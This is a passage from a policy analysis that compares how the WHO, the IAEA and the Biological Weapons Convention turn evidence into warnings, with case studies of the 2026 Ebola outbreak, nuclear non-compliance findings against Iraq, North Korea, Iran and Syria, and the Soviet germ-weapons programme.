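The Director-General consulted both governments and declared an emergency in a statement dated 17 May, though the bulletin gives the 16th. It was the first declaration made before a committee met, according to Anderson (2026) in Health Policy Watch. In the statement, the WHO gave as one reason that eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had counted. The committee met on 19 May and agreed.

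The WHO's first bulletin blamed a "four-week detection gap" between the first patient's symptoms and confirmation, although the dates it gave are only 19 days apart. The actual gap was much longer than four weeks. Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026) reports that in August the WHO's regional director for Africa, Mohamed Janabi, said sequencing put the outbreak's start in February and doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. Estimates from early virus genomes had centred on mid-March, with a range from February to April, so the exact date is uncertain.

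Those genomes also suggested that cases were doubling about every 12 days. At that rate, infections would double during the 12-day decision lag and grow roughly 130-fold during an 84-day detection lag. Even an instant declaration on 5 May could have prevented only a small part of the damage. There were 246 suspected cases at confirmation, about five times as many as when health officials announced the West African epidemic, according to Think Global Health (2026).

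The early response looked prompt. Donors pledged money within days, and by 20 May the WHO and the Congolese health ministry had flown 35 experts and nearly seven tonnes of supplies to the affected province. But Africa CDC alleged on 28 May that pledges had dropped from $500 million to $290 million in a week. Maxmen (2026) reported in *‘We Live With Fear’* that health workers lacked tests and protective equipment in June because fighting and travel bans imposed against WHO advice had disrupted supplies.

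| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases in Congo | Confirmed deaths in Congo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 321 | 48 |
| 12 August | 4,665 | 2,184 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 |

Cases doubled about every 19 days between the first two dates, partly because laboratories were testing more people. Between the last two, they doubled about every 78 days. The epidemic slowed but was not under control. By August it had infected at least 155 health workers, and the WHO (2026) had recorded 12 attacks on health care. A treatment trial began enrolling patients on 2 July, and on 7 August WHO advisers recommended a trial of Ervebo, the licensed vaccine against the Zaire species.

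Stopping Ebola without a vaccine depends on finding everyone a patient may have infected and watching them for 21 days. The target is to follow up 95% of these contacts, but teams reached between 79% and 84% in the eight weeks before December, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). They therefore missed at least three times as many people as the target allows. The main problem was late detection at first, and has since been the slow and incomplete response.

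### Why Uganda did better

Uganda faced the same virus in the same week and contained it. By 8 July the country had 20 confirmed cases, 15 of them imported from Congo. The Emergency Committee later praised the government for controlling the outbreak rapidly, with no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

Ugandan officials and their partners reviewed their speed against the 7-1-7 target, which the WHO developed with the health organization Resolve to Save Lives. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the responsible health authority and seven days to complete a set of early actions, including an investigation, laboratory confirmation, treatment and infection control, and public information. In *Early Action Review of Detection, Notification, and Response Timeliness*, Kayiwa, Bbuye and colleagues (2026) reconstructed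 the dates with 74 workshop participants.

The first infected traveller crossed the border on 8 May. A community leader alerted the head of the health service on 14 May, so detection took six days, and notification followed the same day. The last of the seven early actions was complete two days later, on 16 May. In an earlier assessment of 41 health events in five countries, only 54% met the detection target, 71% the notification target and 49% the response target.

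Congo missed the targets by a wide margin. Detection took 11 days counting from the first known suspected patient, or about three months if the epidemic began in February. Laboratory confirmation alone took 10 days after the alert.

The comparison makes Uganda look somewhat better than it should. Its response time was measured from when a patient crossed the border, which left out the months of hidden spread in Congo. Uganda had also heard informally about suspected cases in Congo. Most of its patients were travellers looking for specialist care, and there was no war in the affected area. The reviewers were mostly officials and partners who had worked on the response, and Kayiwa and colleagues admit that participants may have wanted to give a good impression.

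Still, Uganda's fast start probably helped. Officials appointed an incident commander within three hours of confirming the first case, and nearly two decades of Ebola-type outbreaks had left the country with trained teams, mobile laboratories and emergency stocks. Uganda had completed its early actions before the WHO published its declaration. Like Taiwan in 2020, it relied more on its own preparation than on the formal alarm.

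### Aid cuts and the American withdrawal

The United States left the WHO in January 2026, after closing its aid agency, USAID, and reducing its disease-control staff. When the outbreak came to light, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the WHO had been "a little late to identify this thing". The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that the organization supports countries' surveillance and does not replace it.

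So far, there is only weak evidence for critics' claim that the cuts caused the late detection. Tedros said it would be difficult to attribute the delay to funding alone, and a WHO specialist said local laboratories had the wrong type of test, not too few tests. Fighting had also displaced more than 100,000 people, including health workers. The cuts may have slowed detection, but Ebola also spread unnoticed in West Africa for about three months in 2013 and 2014, when USAID was intact and the United States was still a WHO member.

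The effect of aid cuts on the response is easier to see. In the opinion article *Trump Gutted USAID. Congo Pays the Price in an Ebola Epidemic*, Gambino and Nabunya (2026) argue that reduced aid has hampered containment, along with conflict, weak health services and the lack of a vaccine. The WHO lists limited resources and transport among the reasons that teams miss contacts, as well as insecurity and community fear. More funding could provide vehicles and protective equipment, but it would not by itself make roads safe.

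American policy also changed the risk for volunteers. Patrick LaRochelle, an American doctor who was exposed to the virus in Congo in May, expected to be flown home quickly, as he had been in 2018, according to Polity's *How Trump's America First policy hit the Ebola response in Congo* (2026). At least three specialist American units had agreed to treat him and an infected colleague, but at least one infected American went to Germany. Foreign doctors who doubt that their own government will take them back may be less willing to go.

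None of this delayed the formal declaration, which came 12 days after the first warning, even though the WHO's largest former contributor had withdrawn. The withdrawal did reduce the help available afterwards, and the declaration could not make up for that loss.

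## Did the power to inspect bring earlier action on nuclear proliferation?

The WHO depends on governments to report outbreaks and test samples. IAEA inspectors can enter a nuclear plant, count what is there and send samples to laboratories abroad. This power is the main reason some people want an "IAEA for AI". If organizations wait because they are unsure of the facts, one with this power should act sooner.

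### How a measurement becomes a warning

Safeguards start with bookkeeping. A country declares what nuclear material it has and where, and each plant records what arrives and what leaves. At regular intervals the operator measures everything on site, and inspectors check some of the measurements. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. The gap between the books and the count is the material unaccounted for:

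material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

The answer is rarely zero, even when no material has been diverted, because no measurement is exact. To decide how large a gap matters, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country could make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

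Suppose a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year, and its measurement errors have a standard deviation of 8 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they can raise the alarm only when more than about 13 kg appears to be missing. Someone who took 8 kg would escape notice about three times in four. Catching 95% of such thefts without more false alarms would require a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg. Accounting alone therefore cannot give a reliable warning in large plants.

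To be useful, a warning must also come before a country has built a bomb. The IAEA bases its timeliness goals on estimates of how long a country would need to turn each material into weapon parts. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

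None of this helps with undeclared material. For that, inspectors use environmental sampling, which Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* describes as a way to check whether a declaration is correct and complete. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory analyses the particles on it. Enrichment changes the share of uranium-235, so a few particles can reveal work that a country has hidden. They do not always reveal who did the work, because particles can arrive on second-hand equipment.

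According to *Proliferation Alert!* (Findlay 2015), a study of how the IAEA reports violations, an inspector who finds a suspicious result first tries to settle it with the plant. If that fails, the result goes through several managers to the head of safeguards, then to the Director General and the Board. At every level, officials may try to resolve the matter quietly with the country, and they have no agreed definition of non-compliance. The IAEA's Statute says the Board "shall" report violations to the Security Council, but the safeguards agreements that most countries sign say only that it "may".

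Quiet handling can work. In 1981 the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify fuel at two reactors, one in India and one in Pakistan. Both governments accepted extra measures, and by the following June he had reported significant progress. Findlay counts the 1981 statement as the only such report about specific countries in the agency's first 34 years.

### Iraq before 1991

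The agency's worst failure came during that quiet period. In June 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi research reactor that was under safeguards, and Iraq then began a secret programme to enrich uranium. Inspectors still visited Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear site, about twice a year and found the declared material in place each time. They had no routine access to the other buildings, where scientists were working on enrichment.

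The inspectors' conclusions about the declared material were correct but falsely reassuring. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq started a crash plan to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under safeguards. Inspectors visited only every six months, so Iraq could have removed the fuel well before anyone checked. The Gulf War ended the plan.

The Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons programmes in April 1991, before the IAEA had found anything. David Kay, an inspector, recalled that the report on the first post-war inspection would still have concluded that Iraq had nothing, but the second inspection found the enrichment programme before that report came out. The IAEA's Board made its first non-compliance finding in July 1991, by 31 votes to 1.

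Staff had learned to check only what a country declared, which resembles the attachment to rules that Barnett and Finnemore found in other bureaucracies. Findlay's later book, *Transforming Nuclear Safeguards Culture*, examines how far such habits contributed to the failure. But governments had written the narrow rules, which gave even a more curious inspector little right to look elsewhere.

### North Korea and the missing 60 grams

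The inspectors did best in the next case, North Korea. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until April 1992, more than four years past the deadline. It then declared a small amount of plutonium, and inspectors made their first visit from 25 May to 7 June.

North Korea had declared a single round of plutonium separation, but the inspectors' samples pointed to at least one earlier round. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the ratio of the two shows roughly when it was separated. The mismatch in the accounts was only 60 grams, less than 1% of a significant quantity and below the 100 grams that inspectors normally treated as a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, argued that they should tell the Director General anyway, because the pattern suggested there was much more plutonium. After considerable debate, his colleagues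 agreed.

In February 1993 the Director General, Hans Blix, asked for a special inspection, which goes beyond the routine sites, of two suspected waste stores. The United States showed the Board satellite pictures of a trench leading from the plutonium laboratory to a buried tank. Board members had never seen intelligence of this kind before. North Korea called the pictures fake, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the treaty. Blix reported North Korea's non-compliance on 31 March, and the Board found the country in non-compliance the next day.

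The Security Council did much less. China objected to a demand, so the Council's resolution of May 1993 only "called upon" North Korea to comply. The United States then negotiated on its own, and in October 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002. The Council imposed sanctions only after North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, thirteen and a half years after the Board's finding.

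In North Korea's case, inspection did bring earlier action. The decision lag was about ten months, and the warning led to a deal that held back plutonium production for eight years. Governments used part of that time badly, because the deal postponed the inspections that might have settled what North Korea had already made.

### The Additional Protocol

These two cases persuaded governments to widen the inspectors' rights. The Board had already confirmed in 1992 that the agency could make special inspections at undeclared places. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that countries can add to their existing inspection agreements. A country that accepts it must also declare uranium mines, research on the nuclear fuel cycle, factories that make centrifuge parts, and certain exports. Inspectors may visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take environmental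 samples. They can now check whether a country's declaration is complete, which they could not do in Iraq.

The protocol has given inspectors more information. South Korea disclosed secret enrichment experiments in 2004 as it prepared its first declaration under the protocol. When Iran applied it voluntarily between late 2003 and early 2006, inspectors learned so much that their reports roughly doubled in length.

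The protocol's main weakness is that countries can refuse it. Around 2020, according to the IAEA, 136 states had a protocol in force, more than two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. But neither North Korea nor Syria had one in force during its dispute, and Iran never ratified the protocol it signed. A government can also take advantage of the time before it ratifies. South Korea turned inspectors away from a laboratory because it had not yet ratified its protocol, and told them to return in a year. By then, according to a former head of Australia's safeguards office, any evidence could have disappeared.

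The protocol also did not change what happens after inspectors find something. It does not mention non-compliance, so the Director General and the Board have the same discretion as before.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors can also tell governments that a danger they fear is absent. By 1997 the IAEA had found no significant conflict between Iraq's latest declaration and its own picture of Iraq's past nuclear programme. Blix suggested informally that the Security Council could treat its nuclear demands as met. The United States wanted to leave more questions open, partly because a clean result would help the countries that wanted to lift sanctions. Inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years.

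Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 with wide powers. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor as head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme, and that documents about a uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. The United States and its allies invaded 13 days later, without the Council's authorization. Their own search teams found no revived programme either.

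Inspectors had missed a large programme in the 1980s, as the invasion's supporters could point out, and this justified some doubt about their findings but not complete disregard. Suppose an official thought a secret programme was as likely as not, and inspectors had an 80% chance of finding one if it existed. A clean result should then lower the official's estimate to about 17%. Inspectors also had much better access in 2003 than in the 1980s. The evidence was good and arrived in time, but the governments that had decided on war did not change course.

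### Iran from 2002 to 2006

Iran's case began on 14 August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group said at a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret facilities at Natanz and Arak. Several governments had briefed the IAEA about possible hidden work since the early 1990s, but too vaguely for it to act. Iran postponed the inspectors' visit from October until February 2003, then admitted that Natanz was an enrichment plant. By November, ElBaradei had reported that Iran had concealed many of its activities and breached its safeguards agreement.

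The main problem was now how to respond to the facts. The United States wanted the Board to declare non-compliance and send the case to the Security Council. ElBaradei used the words "breach" and "failure" instead. The agency's lawyers advised that these meant the same thing as "non-compliance" and that he could choose which to use. He feared that Iran would follow North Korea out of the treaty, and that the United States would respond to a finding of non-compliance as it had with Iraq.

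Britain, France and Germany also wanted time. In October 2003 and November 2004 they persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment, and in return kept the case out of the Council. They lost patience after Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005. The Board made its finding on 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and reported Iran to the Council the following February. The Council imposed sanctions in December 2006.

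About 22 of the 37 months between the press conference and the finding came after the November 2003 report. Weak evidence can explain the delay before that report, but governments chose to wait afterward. Waiting did bring a benefit, because Iran enriched much less uranium while the talks continued than it did after the referral.

The same Board could act quickly when it had no dispute with the accused state, as the case of Libya shows. Libya had secretly bought enrichment equipment for more than a decade, and the IAEA learned of the programme only when Libya renounced it in December 2003, after months of talks with Britain and the United States. Within three months the Board found Libya in non-compliance, but it reported this to the Security Council for information only, as a reward for Libya's cooperation.

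### Syria from 2007 to 2011

On 6 September 2007 Israel destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. The United States told the IAEA in April 2008 that the building had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Neither government had shared its intelligence with the agency while inspectors could still have seen the building. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the site and built something else there.

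Samples still contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs and refused a second visit. Heinonen, by then the head of safeguards, favoured a special inspection. ElBaradei thought the agency had no clear legal basis for one, reasoning that Findlay calls odd given the evidence. Heinonen also told American diplomats he doubted that member states would back a request for a special inspection unless they first gave strong support to an ordinary inspection elsewhere in Syria.

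ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, reported on 24 May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor. The Board found Syria in non-compliance 16 days later, with only 17 of its 35 members in favour. The Security Council took no action. Russia argued that a destroyed reactor threatened nobody, and the civil war in Syria soon became a more urgent concern.

### Iran since 2019

Iran's second case began in 2019, when inspectors found uranium particles in samples from a site that Iran had never declared. They later found particles at other undeclared sites, apparently from work done in the early 2000s. Iran did not explain the particles to the agency's satisfaction, and the Board passed several resolutions asking it to cooperate. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*.

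Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day, as Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral in 20 years* (2026) reports, and the United States joined in. Israel had prepared the attack for months, so the vote probably affected its timing at most. A few days later the Director General, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb. A finding that Iran had broken its reporting duties did not show that an attack was necessary.

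The war ended inspections at the most important sites. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and a new Iranian law had suspended cooperation with it.

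The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). At 60%, this stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities, although Iran would have to enrich it further to reach the usual weapons grade of about 90%. The agency aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but it has not been able to check this stock for about 17 months and cannot establish its present size or location.

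A second war, which began on 28 February 2026, brought more strikes on nuclear facilities. In September the Board sent the case to the Security Council. Iran's ambassador said that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Iran's president said that the country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that an Iranian spokesman blamed the attacks for the supposed non-compliance itself.

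Iran's argument has some force for the period since June 2025, because bombing a site makes it harder to inspect. But it cannot explain the Board's original finding, which came the day before the bombing began and concerned uranium traces that inspectors had been asking about for years. The Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to the loss of access, but ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) also gives the uranium traces as the reason for the referral.

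The referral has changed little so far. Grossi appealed to Iran at a Security Council meeting on 27 October, but China and Russia can veto new sanctions, and Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the move as largely symbolic. In a confidential report of 13 November, the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about the Isfahan plant and did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Grossi told the Board six days later that the only inspections in the past quarter had been at the Bushehr power station. Britain, France, Germany and the United States told the same meeting that no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning to the bombed sites.

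### Where the time went

| Case | Detection lag | First evidence to the IAEA | Board finding | Decision lag | Security Council action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq before 1991 | About 10 years | June 1991 | July 1991 | Weeks | Ordered disarmament in April 1991, before the finding |
| North Korea | About 3 years | June 1992 | 1 April 1993 | 10 months | Mild resolution in May 1993, sanctions in October 2006 |
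| Iraq, 2002–03 | – | None found | None | – | New inspections in November 2002; no authorization for the invasion |
| Iran, first case | About 17 years | August 2002 | 24 September 2005 | 37 months | Sanctions in December 2006 |
| Syria | About 7 years | April 2008 | 9 June 2011 | 37 months | None |
| Iran, second case | About 15 years | 2019 | 12 June 2025 | About 6 years | Met in October 2026, no new measures |

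The detection lags are approximate because they depend on when secret work began. The dates of first evidence also involve judgment. If Iran's first case were dated from the vague briefings of the early 1990s, its decision lag would be about a decade longer.

People who trust inspection see this record as a series of sound warnings that governments ignored or misused. They are right that the warnings were sound. Later evidence confirmed the inspectors' conclusions about Iraq in 1991 and 2003, about Libya, and about Iran's concealment. Governments attacked Iraq in 2003 despite the inspectors' evidence, and Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor without telling the inspectors it existed.

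However, the warnings were rarely early. Of the five countries with serious violations, inspectors exposed only North Korea through their own measurements. A war, an opposition group, a confession and foreign intelligence revealed the others. Inspectors have been much better at checking suspected violations than at discovering new ones. This record does not include any cheating that inspections deterred.

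A rival explanation blames the Board, and Findlay's figures give it some support. Votes for a non-compliance finding fell from 31 in 1991 to 28, 22 and then 17 in 2011, which he takes as evidence that the Board had become more political. The count rose to 19 in 2025. Doubt about the evidence may explain part of the decline, since inspectors had measured North Korea's plutonium but had to infer Syria's reactor from ruins and photographs.

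The IAEA's Board of Governors has usually voted soon after receiving a clear report. It took about a week over Iraq in 1991, a day over North Korea and 16 days over Syria. Most of the delay over Syria came before the report, while the Director General's staff tried to gain access and decided how much to say. The Iranian cases are the only ones in which the Board held strong evidence for long periods without making a finding.

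Politics affects that stage too. Findlay describes how officials use informal briefings to learn what Board members will accept before putting a conclusion in writing. Heinonen, for example, was reluctant to propose a special inspection in Syria without support from governments. A Director General who expects the Board to split has a reason to wait for more evidence. Because government control can be hidden in this way, dates alone cannot show which of the two readings is right.

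Delay gives states time to hide or destroy physical evidence. Iran repainted rooms at a suspected enrichment workshop before inspectors sampled them and later razed a site linked to weapons research, and Syria cleared Dair Alzour. But raising the alarm can also lead the accused state to restrict inspectors' access. North Korea left the IAEA in June 1994, days after the Board condemned it again and cut its technical aid. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol when the Board reported it in 2006. A Director General who keeps quiet for a few more months may therefore be protecting the only source of reliable information. The WHO faces a milder version of this choice when it worries about offending a country with an outbreak.

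Once inspectors report a finding, the great powers decide how to respond. Sanctions followed in 2006 because China and Russia supported them. China shielded North Korea in 1993, and no permanent member wanted to punish Libya, which was cooperating. China and Russia both opposed the 2011 finding against Syria and the 2026 referral of Iran. Inspectors' evidence made it harder for a government to deny the facts, but it did not determine whether anyone would act.

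*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* calls for a clearer technical and legal basis for reporting violations, which would limit this discretion. It argues that Iran exploited the agency's uneven treatment of countries. The Board had made no finding against South Korea or Egypt, although the Director General reported breaches by both. Findlay doubts that any definition would settle borderline cases and wants to keep the flexibility that helped bring Libya back into compliance.

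Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed that the Security Council adopt a general resolution setting out in advance what follows when the agency finds a country in non-compliance. The Council has never adopted such a resolution.

Governments tried a narrower version with Iran. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Security Council suspended its sanctions, but any participant could bring them back by complaining of a serious breach. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could not stop this. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The mechanism worked as intended and was far faster than the 15 months the Council had needed to impose sanctions after the 2005 finding. China and Russia refused to recognize the snapback, and Iran still has not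 let inspectors return to the bombed sites.

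## Biological weapons and risky research: warnings without an inspectorate

IAEA inspectors seldom discovered a secret programme themselves, but they could often establish the facts once somebody else had raised a suspicion. Under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), nobody has that job. Britain's draft of the treaty provided for inspections and banned research on germ weapons. According to Leitenberg's written testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they settled the final wording between them. Because the treaty did not ban research, a government could study dangerous germs and call the work defence.

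### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on germ weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the treaty, its leaders approved a massive expansion. The treaty came into force in March 1975, making the programme illegal.

The Soviet biological weapons program grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran some of them, and a nominally civilian organization called Biopreparat ran others. Standby plants could have made thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of being ordered to start. The planes and bombs could not have reached the American mainland outside Alaska, so Leitenberg concludes that the targets must have been Europe and China.

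Why Soviet leaders took the risk is still unclear. They may have thought the Americans were cheating too. President Richard Nixon's government ended the American programme in November 1969, but a double agent working for the FBI and the US Army kept telling Moscow that it continued in secret. Officials in Washington stopped this deception in mid-1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision. The Central Committee papers he cites contain no mention of it, but they date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision. If the deception did influence Soviet leaders, inspections in the United States could have exposed it.

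### Sverdlovsk

The clearest warning came from an accident in spring 1979, when maintenance staff at Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, failed to replace a filter on an exhaust vent and anthrax spores drifted over the district downwind. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, reports at least 68 deaths. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records, as *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* notes.

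A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed the first report that October. The CIA had picked up similar rumours from an emigrant and judged the evidence insufficient. Analysts then re-examined satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the spring, and found roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister. By 1980 the CIA called the case for a weapons accident circumstantial but "compelling", while Moscow blamed tainted meat.

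The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, to review the evidence. He was doubtful because the reports came mostly second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in the city had noticed nothing unusual. The government had also accused Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. That accusation turned out to be unsupported, which probably made him warier of the next one. In 1988 Soviet scientists presented their version in the United States, and Meselson called it "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax.

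He was wrong, but the analysts had also made a mistake. They believed that inhaled anthrax kills within days, yet deaths had continued for nearly two months, so they supposed that the cloud had killed the first victims and infected meat had killed the later ones. Forgotten studies from the 1950s had already shown that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms, so the cloud alone could explain the deaths.

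Investigators could have settled most of this in a few weeks in Sverdlovsk, but the city was closed to foreigners. In an October 1986 memo, *Anthrax Epidemic in Sverdlovsk 1979, and Soviet Compliance*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg listed the outbreak among the main incidents that had damaged confidence in the treaty. Moscow treated the outbreak as an internal public health matter outside the treaty's duty to consult. The United States could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

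The answer came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that June and again in 1993. Doctors showed them autopsy slides with signs of inhaled anthrax, and the team's map placed nearly all the victims in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. Meselson published the finding in November 1994, more than fifteen years after the accident.

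Even then the experts disagreed about how much anthrax had been released. Meselson estimated between a few milligrams and a gram, while American weapons specialists thought it must have been pounds. The difference matters legally because the treaty allows small quantities for defensive work such as testing vaccines. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who had moved to the United States, said that the plant made anthrax on an industrial scale, and his account is more convincing than a calculation from wind patterns. The physical evidence had established only where the spores came from, and it took a witness to establish the plant's purpose.

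The weak-signals explanation fits Sverdlovsk better than most cases, since able people looked at the same reports and disagreed in good faith. But the signals were weak because the accused government suppressed the evidence.

### What a defector changed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, dates the West's knowledge of the programme's full size to his defection and another in 1992.

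Detection took about fourteen and a half years, counting from the day the treaty came into force. Iraq and Iran hid enrichment work from the IAEA for comparable periods, so the lack of inspectors may not have delayed discovery much. But it did make suspicions take longer to settle. Inspectors needed less than a year to show that North Korea's plutonium accounts were false, while the Sverdlovsk dispute lasted more than a decade.

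After Pasechnik's evidence, doubt was no longer the main obstacle. Bush did not mention the subject when he met the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in Malta that December. The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow on 14 May 1990, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). Leitenberg puts it in mid-March, but Hoffman's date is more likely because he published a Soviet official's notes from the meeting and a letter about the programme that reached Gorbachev the next day.

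The Kremlin papers that Hoffman published also show that in January 1990 the Soviet Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation. The defence minister objected that this would contradict every earlier denial, and the Foreign Ministry withdrew the wording the next day. That August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, read out a prepared statement that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

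British and American leaders and diplomats raised the matter privately as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. They did not accuse Gorbachev in public, probably because they needed his agreement on the future of Germany and had reason to fear that the army would overthrow him. Their persistence won some access, and in January 1991 British and American experts visited several sites and came away more suspicious than before.

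In September 1992 Russia also agreed to open its military laboratories. Its negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996, and three laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg testified in 2014. In 2021 the US State Department stated for the first time that Russia had an offensive programme, but it did not formally raise the charge under the treaty, according to the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. The US State Department (2025) reported on the compliance of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia.

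### The protocol that collapsed in 2001

The Soviet case persuaded many governments that the treaty needed a way to check compliance. In 1995 they began to negotiate a protocol in a body called the Ad Hoc Group. On 30 March 2001 its chair, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, put forward a 210-page compromise, as Rissanen (2001) reported in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*. Under it, countries would have declared their relevant laboratories and plants. Officials would have visited some of these sites, chosen at random, to check the declarations, and any party could have asked for an investigation of a suspected violation.

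More than 50 of the roughly 55 countries taking part had spoken in favour of the protocol text by 24 July, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. The next day the United States rejected it. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and confidential business information at risk (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He told reporters that the ban still bound all 143 parties.

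The technical half of the American argument was serious. Nuclear inspectors can measure plutonium, but a germ weapon can start from a tiny sample, and the same tanks can grow a vaccine or a weapon. Suppose a country declares 100 laboratories, one of them secretly does weapons work, and officials visit five at random each year. The chance that they visit that laboratory within ten years is about 40%. If each visit there has a one-in-four chance of revealing the weapons work, the chance of discovery within ten years falls to about 12%. A government could also choose not to declare its weapons laboratory.

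Supporters could answer that investigations of suspected sites would do better than random visits, as they have for the IAEA. Even a small risk of exposure might also deter a government with a reputation to protect. The closest test was in Iraq after the Gulf War. UN inspectors with sweeping powers traced imports of growth medium, the nutrient bacteria feed on, and found far more than Iraqi hospitals could have used. In July 1995, after four years of inspections, Iraq admitted making germ weapons. So inspections can work, but these took years and depended on Iraq's defeat and a Security Council order.

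The part of the argument about secrecy more plainly protected American interests. American companies led the world in biotechnology and did not want foreign visitors to see their processes. Six weeks after Mahley's speech, *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, and critics thought some of these came close to the treaty's limits.

In December 2001 the United States asked the other parties to end the group's mandate, and the Arms Control Association reported that no other country was in favour. The review conference adjourned for eleven months to avoid breaking down.

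Some defenders of the American decision argue that the talks would have failed anyway, because other governments were withholding consent to win concessions that would have weakened the treaty. The group worked by consensus, so any government could block an agreement. Richard Guthrie, in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), points out that several delegations wanted to go on without the United States and could have done so under a different rule. A protocol without the country with the largest biotechnology industry would have left out much of what it was meant to check, but it would still have given the remaining countries a way to answer accusations against one another, and others could have joined later.

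### The Working Group and its consensus rule

For 21 years after the collapse, the parties met but did not negotiate about verification. The 2022 review conference set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with 60 working days over four years. Its topics include compliance and verification. The conference also asked it to design two new bodies, one to review developments in science and the other to organize help for countries that want to use biology for peaceful purposes.

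This group also decides by consensus, and most of the delay has come from a few delegations. Guthrie reports that Iran repeatedly reopened points on which no other delegation had supported it. Russia objects to how observers may take part in the annual meetings of the parties. As a result, those meetings have taken only the formal decisions needed to schedule the next year's work since 2022.

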